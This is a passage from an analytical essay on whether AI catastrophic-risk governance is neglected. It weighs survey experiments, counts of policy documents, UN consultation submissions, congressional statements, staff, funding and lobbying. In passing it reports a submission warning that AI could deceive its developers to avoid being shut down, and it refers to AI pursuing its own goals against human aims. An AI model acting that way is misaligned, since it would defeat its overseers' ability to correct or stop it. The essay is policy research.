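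These studies mostly compare very different issues, such as war and the deficit, whereas AI issues have a lot in common. News that criminals used AI to break into a hospital's computers could make people more worried about AI escaping human control, much as war news made them more worried about the recession. Zhu mentions a study of media coverage of AIDS, cancer and sexually transmitted diseases, which found that coverage of one either had no effect on coverage of the others or increased it. That study is probably a better guide to how attention to deepfakes affects attention to loss of control than studies of the deficit and the Gulf War are.

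### Percentages on a growing agenda

Agenda researchers often report each issue's percentage of attention. Jennings and colleagues (2011), who study how governments distribute attention across issues, start from the premise that resources are limited and decisions depend on one another. If an agenda's size is fixed, an issue's share gives the same information as its amount. Percentages also make it easier to compare years or institutions with very different totals, such as a parliament that passes 30 laws a year and one that passes 300.

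When the agenda on a topic grows, an issue's share of it no longer shows whether the issue lost attention. Suppose a legislature holds 1,000 hearings a year, of which 10 are about AI, and 2 of those 10 are about catastrophic risk. A few years later it still holds 1,000 hearings, but 40 are about AI, and 4 of those are about catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk has fallen from 20% to 10% of AI hearings but doubled from 0.2% to 0.4% of all hearings. Attention in this legislature is zero-sum, as Zhu says, but the 30 extra AI hearings replaced hearings on subjects like farming and tax.

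Even under a strict zero-sum theory, dividing by attention to AI policy alone is justified only if AI has a fixed allotment of attention of its own, as when an AI committee has a full calendar or a bill has room for only three provisions. Such bottlenecks exist, and people working within one have good reason to track their issue's share.

Attention to a whole policy area can also generate more attention. Wolfe, Jones and Baumgartner (2013), in *A Failure to Communicate*, describe how rising crime in the United States in the 1980s drew media and public attention, which led to more policymaking, which in turn drew more attention. The cycle continued even after the crime rate had stopped rising. During such a cycle, one part of crime policy could have received more hearings each year even as its share of attention fell.

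### Whether stories about catastrophe reduce concern about present harms

The best direct evidence on AI comes from three survey experiments that Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, an online panel: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They randomly assigned participants to read either no headlines or five headlines, with short lead texts, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

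In Study 1, participants then rated how capable AI is of causing different outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi realized that this question might mix up probability and severity, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. Study 3 used all three questions. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the average rating compared with no headlines. P values, adjusted for multiple tests, are in brackets.

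| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1–5) | +0.28 (<0.01) | not asked | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18 (<0.01) | not asked | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | not asked | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | not asked | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

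Five of the six estimates for immediate harms are positive, though only one of those is statistically significant after adjustment. The exception is a 0.42-point drop in the perceived impact of immediate harms in Study 2, which just misses significance at the 0.05 level. The drop did not recur in Study 3, where the unadjusted P value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points. That interval makes a large distraction effect unlikely, but a small one is still possible. In Study 2, half the participants were British and every participant rated one randomly chosen statement per category, whereas those in Study 3 were all American and rated every statement.

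Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that they have no consistent evidence of distraction. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones. But rating scales are a weak test of competition because a participant can give every danger a 9. The first two studies also included ranking questions, which force a choice, but Hoes and Gilardi base their conclusion on the ratings. Reading five headlines once is also much less exposure than years of news coverage.

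The reverse effect, in which stories about bias or job losses make people less worried about catastrophe, would matter more for catastrophic risk's own share of attention. A commenter on *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a blog post about the experiments, points out that the published finding does not show whether this happens, and that there is no strong reason to assume the effect is the same in both directions. Hoes and Gilardi's public data include most of what is needed to check, since one group read only about immediate harms and participants in every group rated existential risks.

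Evidence from outside the laboratory has a different weakness. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reviews the distraction argument and finds it largely unsupported, because attention to immediate harms has not fallen and has sometimes grown alongside discussion of existential risk. This measure of absolute attention rules out an outright decline, but it can't show how much more attention immediate harms would have received without discussion of existential risk. For the same reason, growth in catastrophic-risk work doesn't show that other issues haven't drawn attention away from it.

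### Whether everyday concerns build demand for broader rules

Attention to other AI issues might even help address catastrophic risk. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigners should talk to the public about jobs and children rather than extinction, then use the resulting pressure to win rules that also reduce catastrophic risk.

An October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents picked the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall and last or second-to-last in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

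This method, called maximum difference scaling, is good for ranking messages because respondents can't rate everything highly. But because one message can score better only if others score worse, the results can't show displacement, such as whether hearing about jobs makes people less worried about extinction. Without a group that saw no messages, they also can't show whether the existential messages motivated people a little, had no effect, or discouraged them. Choosing a message in a survey also takes much less effort than writing to a legislator.

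Catastrophic risk also did better in the ranking than the title suggests. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, a central kind of AI catastrophe, did moderately well, though Trippenbach and colleagues think security worries at the time probably raised these scores. Jobs may be a weaker theme than their score implies. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected them to politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

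The argument about how public concern affects policy does not depend much on the survey. When many groups worry about different effects of AI, politicians face what Trippenbach and colleagues call "policy demand", and the laws they pass can address more than the harm that caused the outcry. For instance, public anger about suicides linked to chatbots could lead to mandatory safety tests before a model's release, independent audits, liability rules and whistleblower protection, all of which could also help with catastrophic risk. Trippenbach and colleagues cite environmental policy as a precedent, since it brought together concerns as different as air quality, biodiversity and energy security.

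They acknowledge that this might not happen. A campaign could stop at age limits for chatbots, which might calm the public without giving any regulator the ability to inspect a dangerous model. It could also provoke organized opposition. They say someone has to deliberately link the everyday harm to the broader rule. If they are right, growth in the rest of AI policy could make an extra catastrophic-risk specialist more valuable, because someone has to turn a bill about chatbots and teenagers into one that requires testing for dangerous abilities.

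More recent polling fits part of this argument. In Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), respondents supported six policies whether or not they worried about future AI catastrophes. The policies included government testing of AI systems, incident reporting and a "kill switch" that companies could use in a crisis. So people can support rules that would help prevent a catastrophe without fearing one. But people who support a policy don't necessarily demand it. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that most of the public already favors strong AI regulation but ranks AI low among its problems, and that when voters care little about an issue, elites and institutions mostly decide the outcome.

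### Legislators' time and funders' budgets

The experiments and message tests measure only public concern, where competition between AI issues seems weak, so we can infer little from them about legislators. Wolfe and colleagues complain that most studies of media influence examine only its effects on the public, and that researchers know even less about how the public, the media and policy affect one another. One study they describe found that media coverage affected how quickly a bill became law but had no direct effect on whether it passed.

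Issues probably compete more for legislators' time than for public concern, because a committee can't hold two hearings at once, while a voter can worry about both deepfakes and bioweapons. Wolfe and colleagues describe governments as having limited capacity to process information, which leads them to respond out of proportion to the problems they face. Jones and Baumgartner also develop this idea in *The Politics of Attention*. Limited capacity is good reason to expect competition between issues in general, but it doesn't show that a hearing on deepfakes displaces one on loss of control rather than one on highways.

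Bevan and Jennings, in *Representation, Agendas and Institutions*, compared American and British speeches, laws and budgets from 1951 to 2003 with what the public in each country called the most important problem. Leaders' speeches followed the public's priorities more closely than laws and budgets did. If AI follows the same pattern, a surge of public worry about AI and jobs would change leaders' speeches well before it changed government budgets.

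The evidence on AI advocacy groups is mostly the judgement of people who have watched them. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* quotes a comment by Arvind Narayanan, a researcher who used to accept the distraction argument and now says it was wrong. Narayanan thinks that distraction has not happened either in individual opinion or among the coalitions that influence policy. In Narayanan's view, AI safety and AI ethics groups have often benefited from each other's work since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, even though they are generally unwilling to cooperate. The post agrees about public opinion but argues that the ethics side has done harm in Washington by making "safety" a toxic word there, which would mean that one issue can damage another without taking any of its time or money.

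In the short run, AI issues inevitably compete for money, because a foundation with $10 million to give this year can't spend the same dollar on both algorithmic bias and loss of control. Over several years, the foundation can raise its budget, and new donors can arrive who would never have given to catastrophic risk. The commenter on the blog post who raised the question of the reverse effect also warns that people who see a short-term harm as the real problem may draw funding and talent away from alignment research and technical governance, but gives no figures. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, says that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A useful test would follow individual grantmakers as they expand into other AI issues and check whether their catastrophic-risk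 grants shrink, hold steady or grow more slowly than those of similar funders that did not expand.

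## Counts of policy documents, consultation submissions and legislators

Surveys and experiments show how people react to talk of catastrophe, but not how much of that talk reaches policymaking. Researchers and advocates have measured this by counting mentions of catastrophic risk in US federal documents, submissions to a United Nations consultation, and public statements by members of Congress. Their results depend heavily on what they counted as a mention and what they divided the mentions by.

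### Federal documents

In their September 2026 study of 684 US federal documents, Hung and colleagues measured the breadth and depth of coverage of each AI risk. Breadth is the percentage of documents that mention the risk. Depth is the percentage of those that mention the risk that also treat it in detail, which usually means at least a paragraph describing measures against it, with clear procedures. A document that names a risk in a sentence or two and proposes nothing raises breadth but lowers depth. The table shows nine of the study's 24 categories.

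| Risk | Documents that mention it | Breadth | Documents that treat it in detail | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 48.5% | 73 | 22% |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 36.7% | 41 | 16% |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 26.9% | 48 | 26% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 | 33% |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 12.7% | 37 | 43% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 5.6% | 10 | 26% |
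| Toxic content | 38 | 5.6% | 17 | 45% |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 5.6% | 2 | 5% |
| Inequality and job quality | 36 | 5.3% | 7 | 19% |

The category closest to loss of control is AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values. Only 38 documents from January 2020 to January 20, 2026 mention it, and 10 cover it in detail. The share measure would suggest neglect of this risk, but also of toxic content and environmental harm, which appear just as rarely, and of inequality and job quality, which appear slightly less often. In the message tests by Trippenbach and colleagues, jobs came first with the public and existential risk came last, but federal documents mention the two about equally rarely. The documents treat AI's own goals in more depth than inequality and job quality, but the order would have been reversed if three fewer documents had covered AI's own goals in detail.

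Dangerous capabilities get much more coverage. This category includes AI systems that could cause mass harm through skills such as developing weapons, attacking computers or deceiving people, whether a malicious user directs them or they act against human aims on their own. It ranks ninth of the 24 categories by breadth, and the median category appears in about 86 documents. By this measure, one part of catastrophic risk gets more attention than most AI risks.

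Catastrophic risk includes both categories, but adding 38 to 123 could count some documents twice. Between 123 and 161 documents, or 18% to 24%, therefore mention at least one of the two. The study has another category for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, much of which also belongs in the count. However, the appendix swaps that category's description with the one for fraud and scams, so it isn't clear which figures belong to which category. Some people would also include competitive dynamics, the danger that companies or countries racing each other will release unsafe systems, which would bring the share to at least 37%. The same 684 documents can therefore support a figure of 5.6%, 18% or 37%, depending on how broadly catastrophic risk is defined.

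The share also depends on which documents are counted. One of the 684 documents is a section of a flood-forecasting law about a research fellowship at the National Weather Service, which lists AI as a possible research priority. Another is a law on AI training for officials who handle government purchasing. Nobody would expect either to discuss loss of control. If a third of the documents were like these two, removing them would raise the share that mentions AI's own goals from 5.6% to 8.3%, even though officials had written nothing more on the subject.

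Dividing by mentions instead of documents gives a lower figure. The 684 documents contain 2,628 mentions of a risk category, or nearly four each, and AI's own goals account for 1.4% of those mentions. Dangerous capabilities account for 4.7%, slightly more than the 4.2% each category would have if all 24 appeared equally often. These shares add up to 100%, so they are closer to the share measure than breadth is. But they depend on how finely the researchers divided each subject. Discrimination has one category for unfair treatment and another for AI that works less well for some groups, and a bill about biased hiring software could easily count in both.

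The absolute numbers need as much care. Hung and colleagues count a bill the same whether or not it became law, and give a major executive order no more weight than a narrow technical provision. The 10 detailed treatments of AI's own goals therefore cannot be read as 10 laws. Franklin's scoring of 21 laws and policies gives extra credit for enforcement, so many such texts would score lower under it. Some national security documents may also be classified, so the counts probably miss more work on weapons than on job quality.

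An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, classified the documents after a pilot that compared several models with human experts on six documents. Small error rates can distort the figures for rare categories. If the model wrongly flagged 2% of the documents that don't discuss AI's own goals, about 13 of the 38 mentions would be false positives.

The study's single total for six years is a more basic problem for measuring neglect, because it can't show whether catastrophic risk's share fell while the number of documents rose. The study also ends before a busy period. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Office of Rep. Whitesides presents the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would have a federal standards agency track how far AI is helping to build its successors,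 as a direct response to this request. The Office of Sen. Sanders announced a bill that would pause the development of increasingly powerful AI and ban systems that people cannot fully control. If both bills earned a "detailed" score for AI's own goals, the total with that score would rise from 10 to 12, an increase of 20%.

### Submissions to the United Nations

The 1,534 submissions to the UN consultation described earlier, held for the Global Dialogue on AI governance, show even more clearly how much the numerator matters. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, by the head of CeSIA and colleagues, searched them for exact text strings. A commenter then had an AI model read every submission for concern about loss of control, and the author responded with a narrower recount.

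| What counts as a mention | Submissions | Share of 1,534 |
|---|---|---|
| Contains "cyber" | 518 | 34% |
| Discusses biological risk | 32 | 2% |
| Contains "superintelligence" | 15 | 1% |
| Contains "takeover" | 1 | 0.07% |
| Raises loss of control, catastrophic misalignment or similar | 108 | 7% |
| Has CeSIA's tag "AI pursuing its own goals" | 64 | 4% |
| Has that tag and discusses extinction, disempowerment or uncontrollable superintelligence | about 9 | 0.6% |

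Searching for single words misses many relevant passages. The commenter quotes a passage from the African Union's submission warning that AI could deceive its developers to avoid being shut down. The passage is plainly about loss of control but doesn't contain the word "takeover". A search can also return irrelevant passages, since "cyber" might match a paragraph about cyberbullying.

The author replied that many of the commenter's quotations were not about human survival as such, and kept the claim that under 1% of submissions discuss existential risk. That is fair, but loss of control can be catastrophic without threatening the whole species. The 7% figure is therefore the better estimate for catastrophic risk as this debate usually understands it, though it includes some borderline cases. The count of nine may also be too low even for existential risk alone, because the author looked for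 existential language only in the 64 tagged submissions, and the commenter had found 108 with related concerns.

CeSIA's tag has nearly the same name as the category in the federal study. If the two mean the same thing, UN submissions mention the subject slightly less often than federal documents, at 4% compared with 5.6%. A search for "takeover" would suggest a much larger difference.

More than 200 submissions, or 13%, call for "red lines", meaning limits that no AI developer or user may cross. Counting all of them as attention to catastrophic risk would overstate that attention, because lists of red lines often mix different kinds of harm. CeSIA's own submission includes child safety alongside biological risks and weapons of mass destruction.

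The broad count is more encouraging in absolute terms than the post suggests. The 108 submissions are more than twice the post's estimate of 45 organizations in the specialist field. Some came from bodies with much wider interests, such as the African Union and the G20 Interfaith Forum, which a count of specialist groups alone would miss.

Counting text can also miss people who are worried but keep quiet. The post describes how about ten civil society organizations, most of which had signed a public call for AI red lines, wrote a joint submission to an international consultation. They feared that naming a risk would get the submission dismissed, so it named none, not even cyberattacks. CeSIA considered signing for two weeks, then declined and sent its own submission. If this is common, part of the low share comes from caution rather than a lack of people, and persuading existing organizations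 to speak openly might help more than hiring another specialist.

The post encourages readers to contribute to consultations because so few submissions raise these risks that another would be unusually visible. If returns were logarithmic, the next submission would be worth k/9 by the narrow count and k/108 by the broad one, a twelvefold difference due entirely to the definition. The post also argues that policymakers need to hear the same message from several independent sources before they act. In that case, returns may rise at first, and a lone submission could be very visible but achieve little.

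### Members of Congress

The same post says that by mid-2026, 40 sitting members of Congress had publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. In a comment, the author gives the number as 39 (18 Republicans and 21 Democrats). Either number is about 7% of the 535 voting members of Congress.

The post credits an "AIPN tracker" but does not list the members. AIPN is probably the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group whose president of government affairs, Mark Beall, spoke at a roundtable described by the Office of Rep. Min. According to the post, the number of members has risen from "a handful" in early 2023 and doubles roughly every 5.5 months. At that rate, 5 members would have doubled seven times in the roughly 40 months to mid-2026, reaching 640. Going from 5 to 40 takes only three doublings, or one about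 every 13 months. The 5.5-month rate might describe a recent spurt, but not the whole period.

Even the slower rate could mislead, because the tracker appears to count every member who has ever raised the subject. A member who mentioned AGI once in 2023 and never again would still count in 2026. A total like this rises whenever a member raises the subject for the first time and falls only when a counted member leaves Congress, so it can grow even while members spend less time on the subject each month.

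It is also hard to define "discussing" AGI. At a House hearing in June 2025, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix*, described its rogue AI army as a form of AGI, and then warned that China was trying to dominate AGI (U.S. Congress, 2025). His remarks could count as being about loss of control or about China. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Representative Jill Tokuda asking Beall, a witness at that hearing, whether any nation, including the United States, might lose control of its AI. At the roundtable in April 2026, Representative Eli Crane asked whether anyone on the panel thought the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". A question like that could count as concern or as curiosity.

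An earlier count used a different criterion. For *What Washington Says About AGI*, a January 2026 post, Zephaniah Roe had one AI model research every member's public statements and another score how seriously each member took AGI. The result was "roughly 20" members, and the post lists 21. By Roe's descriptions, seven of these were concerned mainly or only with winning the race against China, and another three were only partly or perhaps concerned about safety. The remaining 11 had a clearer concern about safety, though for one of them the evidence was very few statements. Because the 21 were counted for taking AGI seriously, whether or not they worried about safety, the difference between 21 and the later count of 40 doesn't show that concern doubled in six months.

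The most recent count is much higher. *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, 2026) gave 42 senators and 120 House members of the incoming Congress an A or a B for statements that take catastrophic risk seriously.

| Date | Members | Share of 535 | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 21 | 4% | Takes AGI seriously, for any reason |
| Mid-2026 | 40 | 7% | Has publicly discussed AGI or loss of control |
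| November 2026 | 162 | 30% | Has made statements taking catastrophic risk seriously |

Some of this rise is probably real. In September, people inside the AI company Anthropic warned that AI could end humanity, and *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported the alarm that followed. But some of the rise may also come from Amram's rubric, which differs from the earlier ones, and from the newly elected members included in the November count. Claude assigned the initial grades, and Amram then checked those of nearly every senator but was less thorough with the House. Roe published the quotations behind the January count, so someone could grade them by Amram's rubric and see how much of the increase remains.

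A percentage of all 535 members shows how widely concern has spread through Congress, whereas the share measure would compare members who discuss catastrophic risk with members who discuss AI at all. Roe's search found no substantial quotations about AI from 151 members, which leaves 384. NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, a June 2026 survey, found enough material to classify 256 members as positive, critical or mixed toward AI. If all 40 members in the mid-2026 count belong to both groups, they make up 10% of the 384 and 16% of the 256. These figures count people rather than time, so a member who gives fifty speeches on deepfakes and one on loss of control counts in full.

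The survey also shows that such labels are unstable. When NOTUS emailed members to ask whether they agreed with their classification, aides to several Democrats objected that "critical" was too simple, and about a dozen members moved out of that category. Neither Roe nor Amram describes giving members a similar chance to respond.

Legislators, like documents, can differ in how deeply they engage with the risk. The CeSIA post ranks policymakers from Level 0, where they know that serious people see a big problem, to Level 3, where they push for safety even at some cost to themselves. It places the 40 members' public discussions at Level 0 or 1 and counts roughly three members at Level 3. Counting only Level 3 members reduces the share of Congress in mid-2026 from 7% to about 0.6%.

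### From counts to marginal returns

The 80,000 Hours formula uses the number of people or dollars already at work, whereas counts of mentions reflect the combined result of that work, news events and other people's efforts. If the 10 detailed federal documents on AI's own goals existed because two people in Washington drafted such provisions, a newcomer who did as well as they had would add five more. If the same 10 documents were all that a hundred people had achieved, because officials had cut their paragraphs from nearly every draft, a newcomer with the same success rate would add a tenth of a document.

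A rising count doesn't show that the field is getting crowded, either. The number of members in the table quadrupled between mid-2026 and November, but advocacy groups can hardly have quadrupled their staff in under five months. If the September warnings caused much of the rise, they may also have made each advocate more useful, because newly worried legislators need someone to explain what a bill should contain.

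The marginal return can also rise with the count when a bill is close to passing, as with the bill that was three votes short. Amram's 42 senators are nine short of a 51-vote majority, so each additional senator could matter more than the first few did.

However, Amram grades members' statements, not their votes. A commenter on Roe's post who works in politics notes that a member can express concern about an issue and then oppose every bill on it, since legislation always has flaws to object to. In late September, weeks after the alarm in Congress, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterms was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs.

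Counts are more useful for deciding where to work on catastrophic risk than for deciding whether to work on it at all. The 151 members without substantial public statements on AI are people to approach, and the 32 UN submissions on biological risk suggest that others have done little to explain the subject in that forum. A low count is a reason to ask whether the audience would listen, but it can't settle the question, because some of those members may have heard the arguments in private and rejected them.

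Evidence about marginal returns is better when both the effort and the result are known. The CeSIA post describes one such case, in which a single employee of the campaign group ControlAI approached Canadian members of parliament and brought together a cross-party group who publicly signed a statement. The campaign led to a series of hearings on the risks of superintelligence. This is better evidence of what one person can do than the percentage of Canadian legislators who have mentioned AGI would be. But an advocate chose this success story, and to estimate the return on the next such campaign we would also need to know how many similar ones achieved nothing.

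## Counts of staff, funding, lobbying and election spending

Counts of staff and money are closer to what the 80,000 Hours formula requires than counts of documents are, but deciding whom to include takes a lot of guesswork.

### How many people there are

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) is the source of CeSIA's figure of roughly 500 people. It measures staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one person's full working time, and counts technical research separately from policy, governance and advocacy. It puts the non-technical side at about 500 FTEs in 2025, compared with an estimate of 100 in 2022.

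McAleese listed organizations, looked at each one's staff page, LinkedIn presence and published work, and then made what the post calls an intuitive guess of its full-time equivalent staff (FTEs). The text of the post gives 49 organizations and 500 FTEs, but its table has 45 organizations and 489 FTEs. McAleese may have updated one and not the other. The staff totals differ by about 2%, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the individual guesses.

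The growth rate is much less certain. Growth from 100 to 500 FTEs in three years is about 71% a year. McAleese reports about 30% a year, based on a straight line fitted to the years 2010 to 2025. A straight line adds the same number of people every year, so its percentage growth falls over time. McAleese also assumes that every organization has always had its current staff, so the total rises only when somebody founds a new one. Organizations founded by the end of 2022 account for 294 of the 489 FTEs in the table, so on this method the field grew by 66% in the next three years, or only about 18% a year.

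The real annual growth rate is probably between 18% and 71%. The old estimate of 100 was too low if McAleese missed organizations in 2022, and 294 is too high if the older organizations have hired since then. If returns are logarithmic, growth from 100 to 500 specialists cuts the value of adding one more to 20% of what it was, while growth from 294 to 489 cuts it to 60%. So even people who accept the absolute measure can disagree by a factor of three about how much more crowded the field has become.

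The total could also be too low. A commenter on the post noticed that McAleese keeps revising past counts upward. In 2022, McAleese thought that fewer than 50 technical researchers were working in 2016, but the 2025 post puts that number above 100. The commenter reasoned that if each new count adds people who had already been in the field for years, the latest one probably needs to rise by another 50–100%, which would put the non-technical field at roughly 730 to 980 FTEs.

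This argument is weaker than it looks. It concerns technical researchers. McAleese also replied that the constant-staff assumption was new in 2025 and had raised the figures for earlier years, so that part of the revision isn't evidence that the earlier count missed people. If McAleese missed the same proportion of people in 2022 and 2025, correcting for it wouldn't change the estimate of growth.

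Some entries may be too high. The table includes 15 FTEs at the Ada Lovelace Institute, 15 at the AI Now Institute and 25 at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, all of which study many effects of AI on society besides catastrophe. Without them, the total is 434. If a quarter of their work reduces catastrophic risk (a spillover of 0.25), the total is about 448. Either way the count falls by around a tenth, so how these three are counted matters less than the possible undercount.

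Organizations that McAleese labels as advocacy have 79 of the 489 FTEs in the inventory, or 16%. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* cites an estimate by Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy that US AI governance has 202.5 FTEs of researchers and 55.75 of advocates, or 3.6 researchers per advocate. If research and advocacy were equally important and had separate logarithmic returns, one more advocate would do 3.6 times as much good as one more researcher. The head of CeSIA thinks there should be at least as many advocates as researchers, and perhaps three times as many. Both CeSIA and the Center for AI Policy do advocacy themselves, but McAleese's independent count also suggests that researchers greatly outnumber advocates.

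### Money for governance work

There seems to be no equally detailed count of funding, but the staff count allows a rough estimate. If one FTE costs $150,000 a year in pay and overheads, the 489 FTEs cost about $73 million a year. The European AI Office and the British and American government institutes employ 85 of them, at a cost of about $13 million, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind employ 20, at a cost of $3 million. The other 384, mostly at nonprofits and universities, would cost about $58 million, much of it presumably paid for by philanthropy.

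Political donations are already large compared with these sums. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger AI rules. That is more than half the assumed yearly cost of everyone in McAleese's table. Philanthropy could grow even faster. In March 2026, Transformer reported that Anthropic employees say they will give away billions of dollars, much of which could go to nonprofits close to the effective altruism movement.

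At $150,000 per FTE, each billion dollars would pay for about 6,700 person-years of work, more than 13 times what the whole non-technical field does in a year. The field couldn't hire that many qualified people quickly. If a large part of the money went to governance, catastrophic risk would still look neglected when measured by staff, but no longer when measured by funding. As in the example of malaria nets and carbon reduction, an extra person could then become more valuable while an extra dollar became less valuable.

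### What to compare the field with

The share measure requires a count of everyone who works on AI policy, and nobody appears to have made one. People therefore compare the 500 specialists with whatever other group they have numbers for.

According to McAleese, 45 researchers listed "AI governance" as an interest on Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, in 2022, and more than 300 did by 2025. These researchers may work on any part of the subject, so the counts are one clue to the growth of AI governance in general rather than of work on catastrophic risk. If the whole AI policy field grew that quickly, nearly sevenfold, the specialists' share of it fell by a quarter assuming their number rose from 100 to 500, or by three-quarters assuming it rose from 294 to 489. But there are fewer of these researchers than there are specialists in McAleese's table, so the label clearly misses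 most of the field, and some of the growth in its use may only reflect fashion.

Governance staff are also commonly compared with the people who build AI. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* quotes figures showing that OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, and that the number of machine-learning papers has doubled roughly every two years. The commenter concludes that the AI capabilities field is growing by something like 30–40% a year. By that estimate, governance staff are falling behind if their number is growing by 18% a year and catching up if it is growing by 71%.

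In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) applies the same idea inside the companies and estimates that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. The estimate covers safety staff generally, many of whom do technical research, so it is weak evidence about governance.

More people building AI could make the danger larger or bring it closer, which would make each governance specialist more valuable. In the 80,000 Hours formula, though, this effect belongs under scale rather than neglectedness, because it doesn't make the specialists' field less crowded. A company that doubles its staff also doesn't necessarily double the risk. Many of OpenAI's 3,000 employees, for example, presumably work in sales, support or administration.

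The CeSIA post compares the field with the climate movement instead. By the 2025 UN climate conference, the UN had admitted 3,907 nongovernmental organizations (NGOs) as observers, about 87 times the 45 organizations in McAleese's table. The author acknowledges that the comparison is loose because the climate observers include industry groups and NGOs of every kind. The author also notes that the environmental movement is more than fifty years old.

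The 1,534 submissions to the UN consultation on AI might be a fairer comparison for the 3,907, since they also came from many kinds of groups with an interest in the subject. The ratio is then about 2.5 to 1. The gap between 1,534 and 45 is mostly the difference between everyone who takes part in discussions of AI and the people who specialize in its worst risks. The climate movement's figure of 3,907 also includes both specialists and occasional participants.

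Still, the size of the climate movement is useful evidence about how many people can work productively on a global problem. In the earlier formula, S is the number of people who can join a field before its good opportunities run low. If S for climate change is in the thousands or more, S for AI could be too, in which case growth from 100 people to 500 would have used up few opportunities. But this assumes that the thousands of climate groups are doing useful work, which we can't tell from their number alone.

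McAleese is wary of all such comparisons. When a commenter raised climate change, McAleese replied that Newton worked out the law of gravitation alone, while the Apollo program had about 400,000 full-time-equivalent workers. McAleese then suggested some projects more similar to AI safety, using estimates from ChatGPT. The Human Genome Project had around 3,000 researchers at about 20 centers, and the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine took about 2,000 researchers, plus 3,000 people in manufacturing and logistics. McAleese concludes from these that a few thousand talented people can make progress on a major technical problem. Someone on the forum replied that having too few people would be much worse than having too many.

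| Comparison group | Size | Relative to AI catastrophic-risk governance | Verdict it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers listing "AI governance" on Google Scholar | More than 300, up from 45 in 2022 | 0.6 times as many people | More neglected than in 2022, because the wider field grew faster |
| OpenAI employees | About 3,000, up from 300 in 2021 | 6 times as many people | More neglected, if the danger grows with the number of people building AI |
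| Human Genome Project | About 3,000 | 6 times as many people | Too small, but a few thousand people might be enough |
| NGO observers at UN climate talks | 3,907 | 87 times as many organizations | Extremely neglected |

The genome and vaccine projects are also a poor guide to governance because their staff had to make something work, and few people were paid to stop them. People who want binding rules on AI have to win against companies and investors who want weaker rules or none, so those opponents' resources are a more relevant comparison than the size of the genome project's staff.

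### Opponents in Brussels and Washington

In 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI, according to figures the CeSIA post cites from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying. Of these, 84 were with industry (including 10 with Google), 12 with civil society and 1 with academics. The post also cites the observatory's figure of 890 full-time-equivalent lobbyists working on EU digital policy in 2025, more than the 720 members of the European Parliament.

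Civil society had 12% of the meetings by the share measure, and under the simple contest formula it would have had about one chance in eight of prevailing over industry. However, meetings are an imperfect measure of effort because officials choose whom to see, so the ratio of seven to one partly reflects their priorities. If officials wouldn't agree to a thirteenth meeting with civil society, hiring another advocate to request it wouldn't help.

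The 12 meetings also can't all have been about catastrophic risk, because civil society groups work on many issues, including facial recognition and copyright. Presumably fewer were about loss of control, and possibly none. The 84 industry meetings aren't a count of opponents either, because companies don't always oppose rules on catastrophic risk. The head of CeSIA argues that industry lobbyists have the easier task because they all want less regulation, while safety advocates make many different demands.

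The industry is less united in the United States. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reports that in one quarter, apparently the third of 2025, Meta spent $5.8 million on federal lobbying, the chipmaker Nvidia $1.9 million, Anthropic $1.01 million and OpenAI $920,000. Nvidia had spent only $80,000 in the same quarter a year earlier. Anthropic lobbies at least partly on the other side, since it supports some safety rules that other companies oppose. The totals show that company spending on lobbying was growing quickly, but they cover every issue a company lobbies on, including chip exports and privacy, so they don't show how much went toward blocking rules on catastrophic risk.

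### Election spending in 2026

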